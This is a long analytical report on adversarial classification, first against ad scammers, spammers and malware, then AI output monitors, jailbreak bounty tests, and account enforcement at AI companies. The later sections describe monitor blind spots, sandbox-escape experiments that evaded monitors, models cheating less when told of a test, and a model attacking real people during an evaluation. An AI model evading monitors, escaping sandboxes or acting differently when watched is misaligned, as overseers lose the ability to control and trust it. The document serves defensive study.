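| Honest | 10.5 | Passes | Pays 1.5 and passes |
| Honest | 11.5 | Passes | Pays 0.5 and passes |
| Honest | 13 | Passes | Passes |

The higher threshold separates the two groups perfectly, but honest advertisers who start between 10 and 12 have to raise their scores to meet it. Those who lack the means to do so, or don't know how, are excluded.

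The result is worse if scammers gain more from passing than honest advertisers do. With a gain of 5, scammers would raise their scores by up to 5 units to pass, so the platform would need a threshold of 15. Honest advertisers who gain only 2 would then give up if they started at 13 or below. The most profitable scams have this larger gain, which is why they could keep running despite Meta's penalty bids.

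Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define "social burden" as the average effort or expense required of people who deserve to pass. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, a defender who gains accuracy by raising the threshold against gaming always increases this burden. The burden can also be unequal. If small firms pay twice as much as large ones for the same improvement in score but are otherwise similar, their burden is twice as large, and the gap grows as the threshold rises.

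Milli and colleagues found a related problem in 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a lender that raised its threshold to counter gaming would burden creditworthy Black borrowers more than creditworthy white ones. The researchers recommend weighing accuracy against this burden, which will often mean setting a threshold below the most accurate one. They also suggest raising the threshold gradually, because people need time to learn how to game a new rule.

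### Why retraining on past data can mislead

A platform that retrains on recent data may also raise its threshold gradually, but for the bad reason that it fits each new threshold to the scammers' last scores. Suppose the threshold is 10 and many scammers score exactly 10. A threshold of 10.1 would have caught them all with almost no harm to honest advertisers, so the retrained classifier uses 10.1, and the scammers then move to 10.1. At one step a week, the platform takes 20 weeks to reach 12.

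The threshold may not stay there. The data now contain scammers below 10, honest advertisers at 12 or above, and nobody in between, so a threshold of 11 looks just as accurate and more lenient. If the platform adopts it, the scammers who start between 9 and 10 come back.

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a defender who improves the classifier every round by observing how people respond. It compares the defender's losses with those under the best single classifier, counting the changes people would have made in response to that classifier. By this standard, 10.1 was never a good threshold. In *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019) prove that, in the worst case, a defender who does nearly as well as possible on the data as they appeared does very badly once people's responses are counted, and vice versa.

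Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, used real email to test whether filters work better when their training accounts for how senders will respond. In their model, the defender commits to a filter first, choosing the weights that should work best after senders have adjusted their messages to it. For each of four email collections, they trained filters on samples of 400 messages from the oldest 4,000 and tested them on the later messages in date order.

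The two best versions of this filter beat two standard filters on the three collections that covered several years. On the fourth, which covered about three months, most methods did about equally well, probably because the spam had hardly changed. A version that assumed the adversary wanted to do as much damage as possible did worse than those that assumed ordinary self-interest. In statistical comparisons across the collections, the best of those was significantly better than the maximum-damage version 48 times and significantly worse nine times.

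Planning ahead took much more computing, and its advantage shrank when the filters had more examples to learn from. The spammers in these collections were responding to the filters email providers used at the time. The test is therefore good evidence that a filter that plans ahead stays effective longer, but it doesn't show how spammers would have responded to that filter.

### Assumptions that fail for scams

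All of these models except the 2017 one assume the defender knows roughly how hard it is for the adversary to change. That assumption may be tolerable. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it did better than a standard classifier even when their estimates of that difficulty were well off and there was only a little gaming.

Cloaking is a more serious problem. A spammer who removes a link or buries the sales pitch in innocent words makes the message less useful, but a cloaker's victims still see the full scam. The cloaker can therefore change the page's score and lose almost nothing, so no threshold keeps the cloaker out. The models fit better where the classifier uses evidence that is harder for a cloaker to change, such as payment history or victims' complaints.

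The models also treat the line between honest and abusive behavior as fixed, whereas platforms rewrite their rules and scammers think of schemes that the rules don't cover. Most assume that the defender has correct labels to learn from. But a platform may find out about a scam weeks later, or never if the victim doesn't complain, and an adversary can submit false complaints about honest competitors.

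### How classifiers age

The best measurements of how classifiers age come from malware research, which has large collections of dated samples. Studies of Android malware had reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as high as 0.99 out of 1. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) re-examined three published classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years, and concluded that such scores were commonly inflated. Some experiments had trained a classifier on newer apps than those used to test it, so it learned from data that would not yet exist in real use. Others had used an unrealistic proportion of malware, which is another form of the base-rate mistake.

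Accuracy declines when the test apps are newer than the training apps, and retraining only partly fixes this. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. This is partly because legitimate apps change too. *DRMD* (2025) points out that developers keep adding features to these apps while malware authors imitate them, so a classifier has to keep learning what legitimate apps look like as well as malware.

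The most encouraging recent result is that retraining can work well with far fewer labels. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) compares ways of choosing which new samples experts should label. On both Android and Windows malware, a good selection method came close to the accuracy of labelling everything with only 10% of the labels. Accuracy over time closely followed whether the features that had separated malware from legitimate software continued to do so, and the best retraining methods preserved or replaced those features.

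Labelling even 10% of new apps by hand may be impractical. *DRMD* cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store and that an average company can review 80 samples a day by hand. Ten percent of 10,000 is 1,000 apps, more than twelve times what that company could review. The estimates date from 2019 and 2016, and Google can afford far more reviewers than an average company, but *CITADEL* (2025) also describes sustained labelling as impractical at Android's scale.

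Phishers seem to put less pressure on classifiers than these figures might suggest. Ousat and colleagues compared the code of the 1,300 phishing kits and found that 276 (21%) were structurally identical to others, though they did not measure how fast kits change. The largest group of similar kits had 17 members, discovered between November 2022 and late February 2023. These used the same code to email stolen data and differed mainly in the messages that victims saw, the intermediate pages and the addresses that received the data.

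Such small differences can fool a detector that compares how pages look. A detector that compared the underlying code would probably have kept working longer. But the code that Ousat and colleagues compared runs on the phisher's server, so an enforcer that only visits the page never sees it. Hosting companies and security firms that obtain the kits are in a better position to use that code.

### What determines the speed of catching up

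An enforcer can't retrain against a new method until it has correct labels for some examples. Let W be the time it needs to collect them, retrain the classifier and put it into use, and let S be the time the adversary then needs to find another method. By the formula used earlier for replaced pages, the adversary has a working method for W / (W + S) of the time. If W is seven days and S is one day, the share is 88%. Cutting W to one day reduces it to 50%. If W stays at seven days but S rises to 30, the share is 19%. Labels for phishing can arrive within hours, but labels for investment scams may take months if victims don't realise that their money is gone. An enforcer that gets its labels late may therefore gain more by using evidence that is hard for the adversary to change than by retraining more often.

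Retraining can make a classifier worse if its own verdicts serve as the labels. Suppose it catches 800 scams of a familiar kind and misses 200 of a new kind. If the enforcer then labels all unflagged items honest, those 200 scams train the next version to treat the new kind as harmless.

Expert labels solve only part of this problem. A common method sends experts the samples the classifier is least certain about, so they never see a scam that it confidently rates as honest. In the 2026 study of malware labelling, the best results came from adding the classifier's own most confident verdicts to the experts' labels. This saves work when those verdicts are mostly right, but it would reinforce a confident mistake about a new attack method.

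Whether retraining catches up also depends on how much the adversary learns from each verdict. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish among 1,024 possibilities, so keeping a single threshold secret is little protection if anyone can test it freely. Real classifiers take longer to work out because they use many features. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how long this takes for two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, using a simulated spammer that could see only whether the filter blocked each test message.

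The spammer typically needed between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the list of words it could use. In the worst run it needed almost 6.5 million. More than half of the disguises it found used at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible, and none used over 50% more. The spammer failed to find a starting point in 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other. Lowd and Meek had set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, which made them harder to evade than an ordinary filter. They noted that a spammer who knew the field could need far fewer tests.

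If every test used up a fake account, 10,000 tests would cost an attacker $800 with the cheapest accounts, at 8 cents each, and $330,000 with accounts at $33 each. Frequent retraining could raise the cost further by making earlier test results useless, but Lowd and Meek left open how much of an attacker's knowledge still applies to a new version of the filter.

Adversaries may also be able to practise elsewhere. *Trident* (2026) describes earlier research that found malware developers often check unfinished versions against public detection tools and revise them until no tool flags them. The company that has to detect the finished malware has no record of the failed attempts.

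### Delayed action and random inspection

An enforcer can make its verdicts less informative by delaying them and issuing them in batches. If it closes an account an hour after the scammer changes something, the scammer can probably tell which change led to the closure, but if it waits two weeks and closes 500 accounts together, the scammer has to guess among many changes.

The delay means two more weeks of victims. In the earlier break-even example, an investment scam needed only 13 hours to pay for itself, so a delay would make it more profitable. Delay makes more sense where the enforcer can prevent the harm without alerting the attacker, as when an email provider moves spam to a junk folder without telling the sender. A spammer can still check the junk folder of a test account, but that takes extra work.

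Random inspection means carefully checking a random sample of items, whatever score the classifier gave them. Suppose a platform receives 10 million advertisements a day and inspects 10,000 of them at random, or one in 1,000. A scammer who places 1,000 advertisements has a 63% chance of having at least one inspected, even if the classifier rates them all as honest. If the platform discovers one scam and can link the scammer's advertisements through a shared payment card, it can find the rest.

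Random inspection also corrects the bias in the training data, but slowly. If one advertisement in 1,000 is a scam, the 10,000 daily checks will find about ten scams. A new method used in a tenth of all scams will turn up about once a day, so an enforcer that needs 30 examples to train a model will wait about a month. Checking widely seen advertisements more often, as Google did in 2011, would shorten the wait for examples of the most harmful scams.

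Making the decision partly random can remove the incentive to game a threshold. In the trust-score example, suppose the chance of acceptance rises steadily from zero at a score of 8.75 to 100% at 11.25. Each extra unit adds 40 percentage points, which is worth 0.8 to someone who gains 2 from passing. The unit still costs 1, so nobody benefits from raising their score. But the platform now accepts 10% of the scammers who score 9 and refuses 10% of the honest advertisers who score 11. The method also fails if people can reapply, because a scammer with a 10% chance each time who applies ten times has a 65% chance of getting in at least once.

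### Hidden features and the right to appeal

The most common of these defences is to hide what a classifier looks for, as Google has done since spammers exploited its paper on PageRank. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy lasts, because details leak and outsiders can learn about the classifier from its decisions.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, show that secrecy can even backfire. People in their model don't know the current classifier, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. A number γ between 0 and 1 describes their memory. Near 0, only the latest classifier matters to them, and near 1, all the old ones count about equally. Compared with a public classifier, the defender's worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of roughly

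1 / (1 − γ)

or, in other conditions, by a factor of k, the largest number of different profiles that people can change to look like the same one. With γ at 0.9, the first factor is 10. Secrecy hurts the defender because people who guess wrongly change their profiles even when it does them no good. When the defender makes a mistake, it then can't tell which of the k original profiles it was looking at, so it learns less from the error.

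This probably matters more for college admissions, one of Shao and colleagues' examples, than for scams. Applicants with good grades also adjust their profiles to suit the rules, whereas most honest advertisers don't study a platform's classifier. In the model, the defender also learns the truth after every decision, which an enforcer against scams can rarely do.

A more certain drawback of secrecy is that it weakens appeals. An honest advertiser who is told only that the account broke the rules on circumventing systems can't correct the problem or produce evidence against the charge. Delayed action makes this harder, since the advertiser may have changed its website several times before the ban. If the platform refused an advertiser at random, the advertiser has no error to point to. But a scammer given a full explanation would learn what to change.

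An enforcer can reduce this conflict by relying on evidence that is hard to fake. It can disclose that it looks for a long record of undisputed payments, because knowing this doesn't make such a record much easier to acquire. It can keep clues that are easy to fake, such as particular wording, secret from everyone except an independent reviewer who decides the appeal. The advertiser would still have to accept a judgement based partly on evidence it had never seen.

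## How classifiers that monitor AI outputs perform under attack

An output monitor is a classifier that reads an AI model's answer, often together with the user's request, and can block or report the answer. A company that screens its own model this way has an advantage over search engines and advertising platforms because the text it has to inspect comes from its own model.

Companies use monitors because training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't work reliably. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Most of the tests described here concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

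### How a monitor stops an answer partway

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early Anthropic system in which one classifier read the user's request and another read the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if that estimate passed a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, for example, if successive estimates were 2%, 3%, 8% and 61%, the system would stop the answer at the fourth token. Waiting for the whole answer would give the classifier more information, but users expect to see the text as the model writes it.

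The software around the classifier matters too. Anthropic's system had a fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. One tester appeared to have beaten the system completely until the researchers found this fault.

One classifier checked the request and the other checked the answer, but testers later found harmful exchanges in which neither part looked harmful by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the request. This increased the computation the monitor required by about 50%, because a larger model had to process every answer.

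Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation required by using a probe, a very small classifier that uses the model's internal activity instead of its text. To write each token, the model computes thousands of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. They calculate that a probe using every layer of one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

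Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is awkward because the labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training treats the paragraph as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to score it at 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token t a weight in the training error of

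exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

where z_t is the probe's raw score at that token, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and the sum covers all the tokens in the exchange. A token with a score of −4 counts about 400 times less than one with a score of +2. The dangerous passage then dominates the error, and the probe can give the shared opening a low score. The averaging prevents one odd token from ending an innocent answer.

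In the finished two-stage system, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of 55% the probe's score and 45% the larger classifier's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a Google system that monitors users' prompts rather than the model's answers. Its probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above a higher one. Only the prompts in between go to a full language model.

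### What the monitor can't see

Ordinary cloaking doesn't work against an output monitor, because the monitor checks the same answer the user would receive and checks it first. If the monitor blocks the answer before it reaches the user, there is also no detection lag.

An adversary has more room to disguise a harmful AI answer than a scam page. The answer only has to make sense to the adversary who asked for it, whereas a scam page has to be clear and persuasive to a stranger.

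However, disguises make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of disguise on Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, using difficult science questions with four options each. The model normally answered 74% correctly, but its score fell to 49% with the first kind and 32% with the second. Guessing would have scored 25%, so an adversary who relied on the second kind would get poor advice. But the gap between the two scores suggests that adversaries may find disguises that lower accuracy even less.

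Classifiers also have no direct access to the user's purpose. A security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about a software flaw and need the same answer, so analyzing the text more carefully won't always distinguish them. A user can also split a task into many requests that each look harmless. A monitor that processes the whole conversation may detect the larger task, but if the requests come from separate conversations or accounts, the company has to link them first.

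### Anthropic's tests with paid attackers

In their first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 actively participated. They tried to get the system to answer ten questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for answers at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards. The researchers told participants how the system worked and which answers had met the standard, which is more help than a real adversary would get.

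The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the system, possibly as few as about 3,200, and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. However, the system refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy.

A later version was practical, raising refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In an automated test on chemical weapons, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and under 5% with them. Some of these attempts had been written to defeat classifiers, but nobody could study this version and adapt the attempts to it. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on an earlier version, which did not have this low refusal rate.

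Cunningham and colleagues come closer to testing robustness and practicality together. They compared four systems on eight questions about weapons and counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Test queries | High-risk attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
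| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last system uses much less compute than the first. If the first added about as much to the compute needed to run the model as the 2025 version did, the last adds less than 1%.

The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The uncertainty is greater than this suggests because one tester's queries are not independent of each other and the researchers changed the questions and rewards during testing. There is good evidence that the cheap system is not much weaker than the expensive ones, but only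 moderate evidence that it is stronger.

Testers found only one high-risk attack on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. It took 30 hours to find and was not universal by the researchers' standard. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the third system either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme's failure to find a successful attack is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

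### Google's tests on cyberattacks

Google's researchers chose cyberattacks, a harder subject to monitor because requests for help with them closely resemble the everyday questions of people who defend computers. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model instructed to act as a classifier, with the probe the researchers selected and a simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt.

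| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless questions about security | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| **Missed** | | | |
| Short, direct attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks within very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
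| Publicly known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| New attacks written by an AI model | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

Both of the better classifiers were far more likely to flag harmless security questions, such as how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, than ordinary prompts. They also missed more attacks when the harmful purpose emerged over several turns. One would expect both weaknesses if a monitor can't detect the user's purpose.

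The averaging probe failed on long prompts because a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere doesn't dilute the score. Using the highest score can cause false alarms, however, because a longer prompt contains more places where innocent text might look harmful. One design that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every attack in a long prompt but also flagged 82% of the innocent long prompts.

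The last row of the table comes closest to testing a monitor against an adaptive adversary. Google kept only attacks that drew a harmful answer from the model, so all of them would have succeeded without a monitor. The selected probe missed 42.5% of them. Google acknowledges in the paper that its techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". It has nevertheless deployed similar probes in Gemini, which makes sense if most people who misuse Gemini are less persistent than a dedicated tester.

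The probe's threshold reflects Google's priorities. The researchers chose it by counting a one-percentage-point rise in the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts as ten times as bad as the same rise in the rate of missed attacks. Because ordinary prompts far outnumber attacks, a single missed attack still counts for much more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, it counts for 10,000 times as much.

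The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as checking every prompt with a language model. When the probe referred about 8% of prompts to Flash, a language model, the overall error was lower than with either alone. A combined system could also match Flash's accuracy at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error were wide, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

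Outside testers have had more success than Anthropic's bounty hunters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, though the best-protected systems were taking longer to break. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The testers broke the first system with a publicly known technique but needed a new one for the second. AISI expects novices to need far longer.

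The fortyfold increase comes from only two systems, and others had improved much less. Protection also varied by subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies (2025) of AISI, reports that defeating safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to defeat, since differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. The difference between subjects fits the view that incentives set the level of abuse, because companies have put the strongest protection where a failure would be most damaging.

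Universal jailbreaks took longer to find in Anthropic's own tests. Testers who found them for the first system in its comparison reported spending 27 hours on average, and the only universal jailbreak found for the second system took 100 hours. These figures are hard to compare with AISI's because the testers, questions and definitions of success differed. AISI's report covers only models released up to October 2025, so its times may not hold for current models.

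Seven hours of expert work is expensive compared with an $0.08 fake account, but an adversary pays for it only once. If an expert charges $200 an hour, the jailbreak costs $1,400, or $1.40 per person if 1,000 people share it. The cost per use depends on how quickly the company finds and blocks the jailbreak.

An adversary can also avoid the monitor by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The user can switch off any monitor that comes with it, and the developer can't repair it afterwards. AISI cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. For abilities that open models will soon have, a good monitor on a closed model mainly delays misuse. AISI argues that the delay is still useful because it gives governments and others time to prepare.

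### Learning from a single attack

If experts can eventually defeat every monitor, a company needs to recover quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested in *Rapid Response* whether a company could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one example. For each of six known families, they gave a language model one successful attack and had it try to write 1,000 similar ones aimed at other forbidden topics. They then trained a classifier on these attacks and on harmless conversations, and used it to screen users' prompts for three models.

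The success rate fell more than 240-fold for attacks from the same families and more than 15-fold for variants that the classifier had not seen. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. Without the artificial examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average across both groups, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers generated the full number of examples.

This is much faster than retraining at an advertising platform, which may need weeks to collect enough examples of a new scam. With artificial examples, most of the delay comes from finding the first real one. Peng and colleagues assumed that the company could recognise successful attacks afterwards, using checks too slow to run while the model is answering. An adversary who uses a jailbreak rarely and doesn't share it might never provide that first example. Bounty programmes help because they pay people to report jailbreaks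 before anyone misuses them.

The experiment also covered only one round. The researchers had prepared the variants in advance, so nobody studied the retrained classifier to find new attacks. They acknowledge that adversaries who knew about the method might find attacks that exploit its weaknesses.

### When one miss is enough

Rapid response allows the first attacks to succeed, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of attempts. A scammer who tries to generate 10,000 messages gets 100, and at the response rates that Kanich and colleagues measured for pharmacy spam, 100 messages would almost certainly sell nothing. Messages tailored by an AI model should do better, but the scammer still needs to send many of them, and every attempt gives the company another chance to detect the scam.

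Someone who wants only one answer about a weapon has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the same monitor in 100 independent attempts. The company may then learn about the jailbreak and block it within hours, but it can't take the answer back. Peng and colleagues likewise conclude that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single output can directly cause substantial harm.

Higher stakes also justify a lower threshold for refusal. If wrongly refusing a student's question does $1 of harm and answering a dangerous one does $1 million on average, the company should refuse whenever the chance of danger is above about one in a million. This caution means more wrongful refusals for students and researchers. Sharma and colleagues found that their practical classifiers raised refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

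Still, Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need correct, detailed answers at many steps to make a weapon, and would often be unable to tell which answers were wrong. Their best tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an adversary has a 60% chance of such an answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

That figure holds only if the steps are independent and the adversary gets just one try at each. It also doesn't apply to a trained chemist who needs help with a single step and has a 60% chance of getting it. But the calculation shows why the tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks. A novice whose technique works on only one question gets stuck at the next, but with a universal jailbreak they can proceed almost as if there were no monitor.

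### Models that recognise tests

Monitors also have to watch the model itself, because AI agents now carry out long tasks and sometimes do things that neither the user nor the developer wanted. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such behaviour detectable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

In one experiment, AISI researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs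 ended in an undetected escape. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, but it missed many of the simpler ones even though it had a full record of what the model did.

A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards, much as a cloaked web page is harmless only when a crawler visits. According to 凤凰网, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation.

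That doesn't prove the model behaved differently, because it may notice a test and still act as it would have anyway. Similarly, most of the popular websites that Chen and colleagues studied treated a visitor with an AI agent's name like any other. To show a change in behaviour, researchers have to compare the same model on the same task when it believes it is being tested and when it doesn't.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, made a comparison of this kind using a task on which models tend to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This is direct evidence of changed behaviour, but it comes from a single task, and the author calls the work very tentative. Telling a model about a test may also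 have a different effect from letting it work this out.

Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure than whether the model recognised a test. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little or nothing about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.

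During an AISI test in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

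## How AI companies enforce usage policies against accounts that return

An output monitor can block an answer, but the person who asked for it can try again or open another account. AI companies therefore also investigate and ban accounts. Their 2026 reports describe dozens of operations they shut down, and a few of the reports describe what the operators did next.

### From one conversation to a network of accounts

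Companies can detect some abuse only by comparing many conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played about three-quarters of the people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign that the user was paying to talk to someone they believed was real. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller tasks.

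Anthropic's investigators get leads from its detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence*. They then look for other accounts that the same people control. Shared payment methods, shared network addresses and synchronised traffic can link these accounts. Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news websites to a single Claude account because they used the same hosting.

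Linking accounts makes enforcement much faster. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each day of discovering any given fake account, so that an account lasts 20 days on average. If an operator runs 100 accounts and the company can link them all, it has a 99% chance of discovering at least one on the first day, and can then close all 100. An operator can limit the damage by dividing the accounts into groups that have nothing in common.

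Links can also lead to accounts that nobody has misused. Anthropic connected nine accounts to Russian freelancers who were writing software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic says that in its weapons cases it banned every account it could link to the operation. A ban is a severe penalty for ordinary work, although the team could easily have moved the drone project to one of the other eight accounts.

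Companies also pass leads to each other. OpenAI told Anthropic about users who had returned to its platform after a ban, which helped Anthropic find an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead on a Cambodian network running romance, investment and gambling scams, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of sexual material involving children to NCMEC, the American clearing house that forwards them to the police.

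Google limits misuse of its Gemini models with classifiers, protections inside the models and account closures. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigated for clients. These investigations let Google study attackers who never used Gemini, which a company with only its own users' conversations cannot do. A later report listed on Google's *Threat Intelligence* page, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, also covers both Gemini and other companies' tools.

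### How long operations ran and whether they came back

The clearest case of a return began in May 2026, when an Anthropic classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to spread more easily and better evade the immune system. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic still investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude covert access to AI models.

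Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the networks that had disguised where the requests came from. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The operator had also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The virus research continued too, and Claude helped edit some of its documents. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts as it finds them.

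Other operators used accounts that belonged to someone else. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model, and anyone who steals one can use the model through that customer's account. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties and media used only stolen keys for a month and broke into at least 14 organisations. Closing such an account also interrupts service for the customer who owns it.

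A French advertising agency owned 70 news websites that published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the agency apparently kept its account for at least 11 more weeks. Anthropic says it acted "early", meaning before the websites had built a real audience, but they had published at least 8,913 articles by then.

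The table gives the timing for these and several other cases. Where it gives a duration, that is usually how long the activity lasted, and the company does not say when it first had enough evidence to act.

| Operation | How the company noticed | How long it ran | Return after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert platform for life scientists (Anthropic) | Classifier blocked a request | Not given | Within days |
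| ShinyHunters' stolen key (Anthropic) | Not given | About three weeks | Not given |
| Hacktivist with stolen keys (Anthropic) | Not given | A month | Not given |
| French network of fake news sites (Anthropic) | Investigation of influence operations in the region | Apparently at least 11 weeks after September 2025 | Not given |
| Russian drone software (Anthropic) | Internal investigation | From mid-May 2026 to August at the latest | Not given |
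| Fake news in Bangladesh, using 29 accounts (Anthropic) | Internal investigation | Not given | Anthropic expects attempts |
| Cambodian scam network (OpenAI) | Lead from WhatsApp | Not given | Not given, but OpenAI took steps to hinder it |

OpenAI's reports give even less detail about timing. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of Chinese accounts, but not how long they had used ChatGPT or how OpenAI found them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "recidivism" by a likely Russian operation, so OpenAI recognises at least some returning users.

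The missing durations matter most for fraud, where each week before detection can add victims, and much less for an influence operation that nobody reads. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. At 300 victims a month, each extra week before detection would mean about 70 more.

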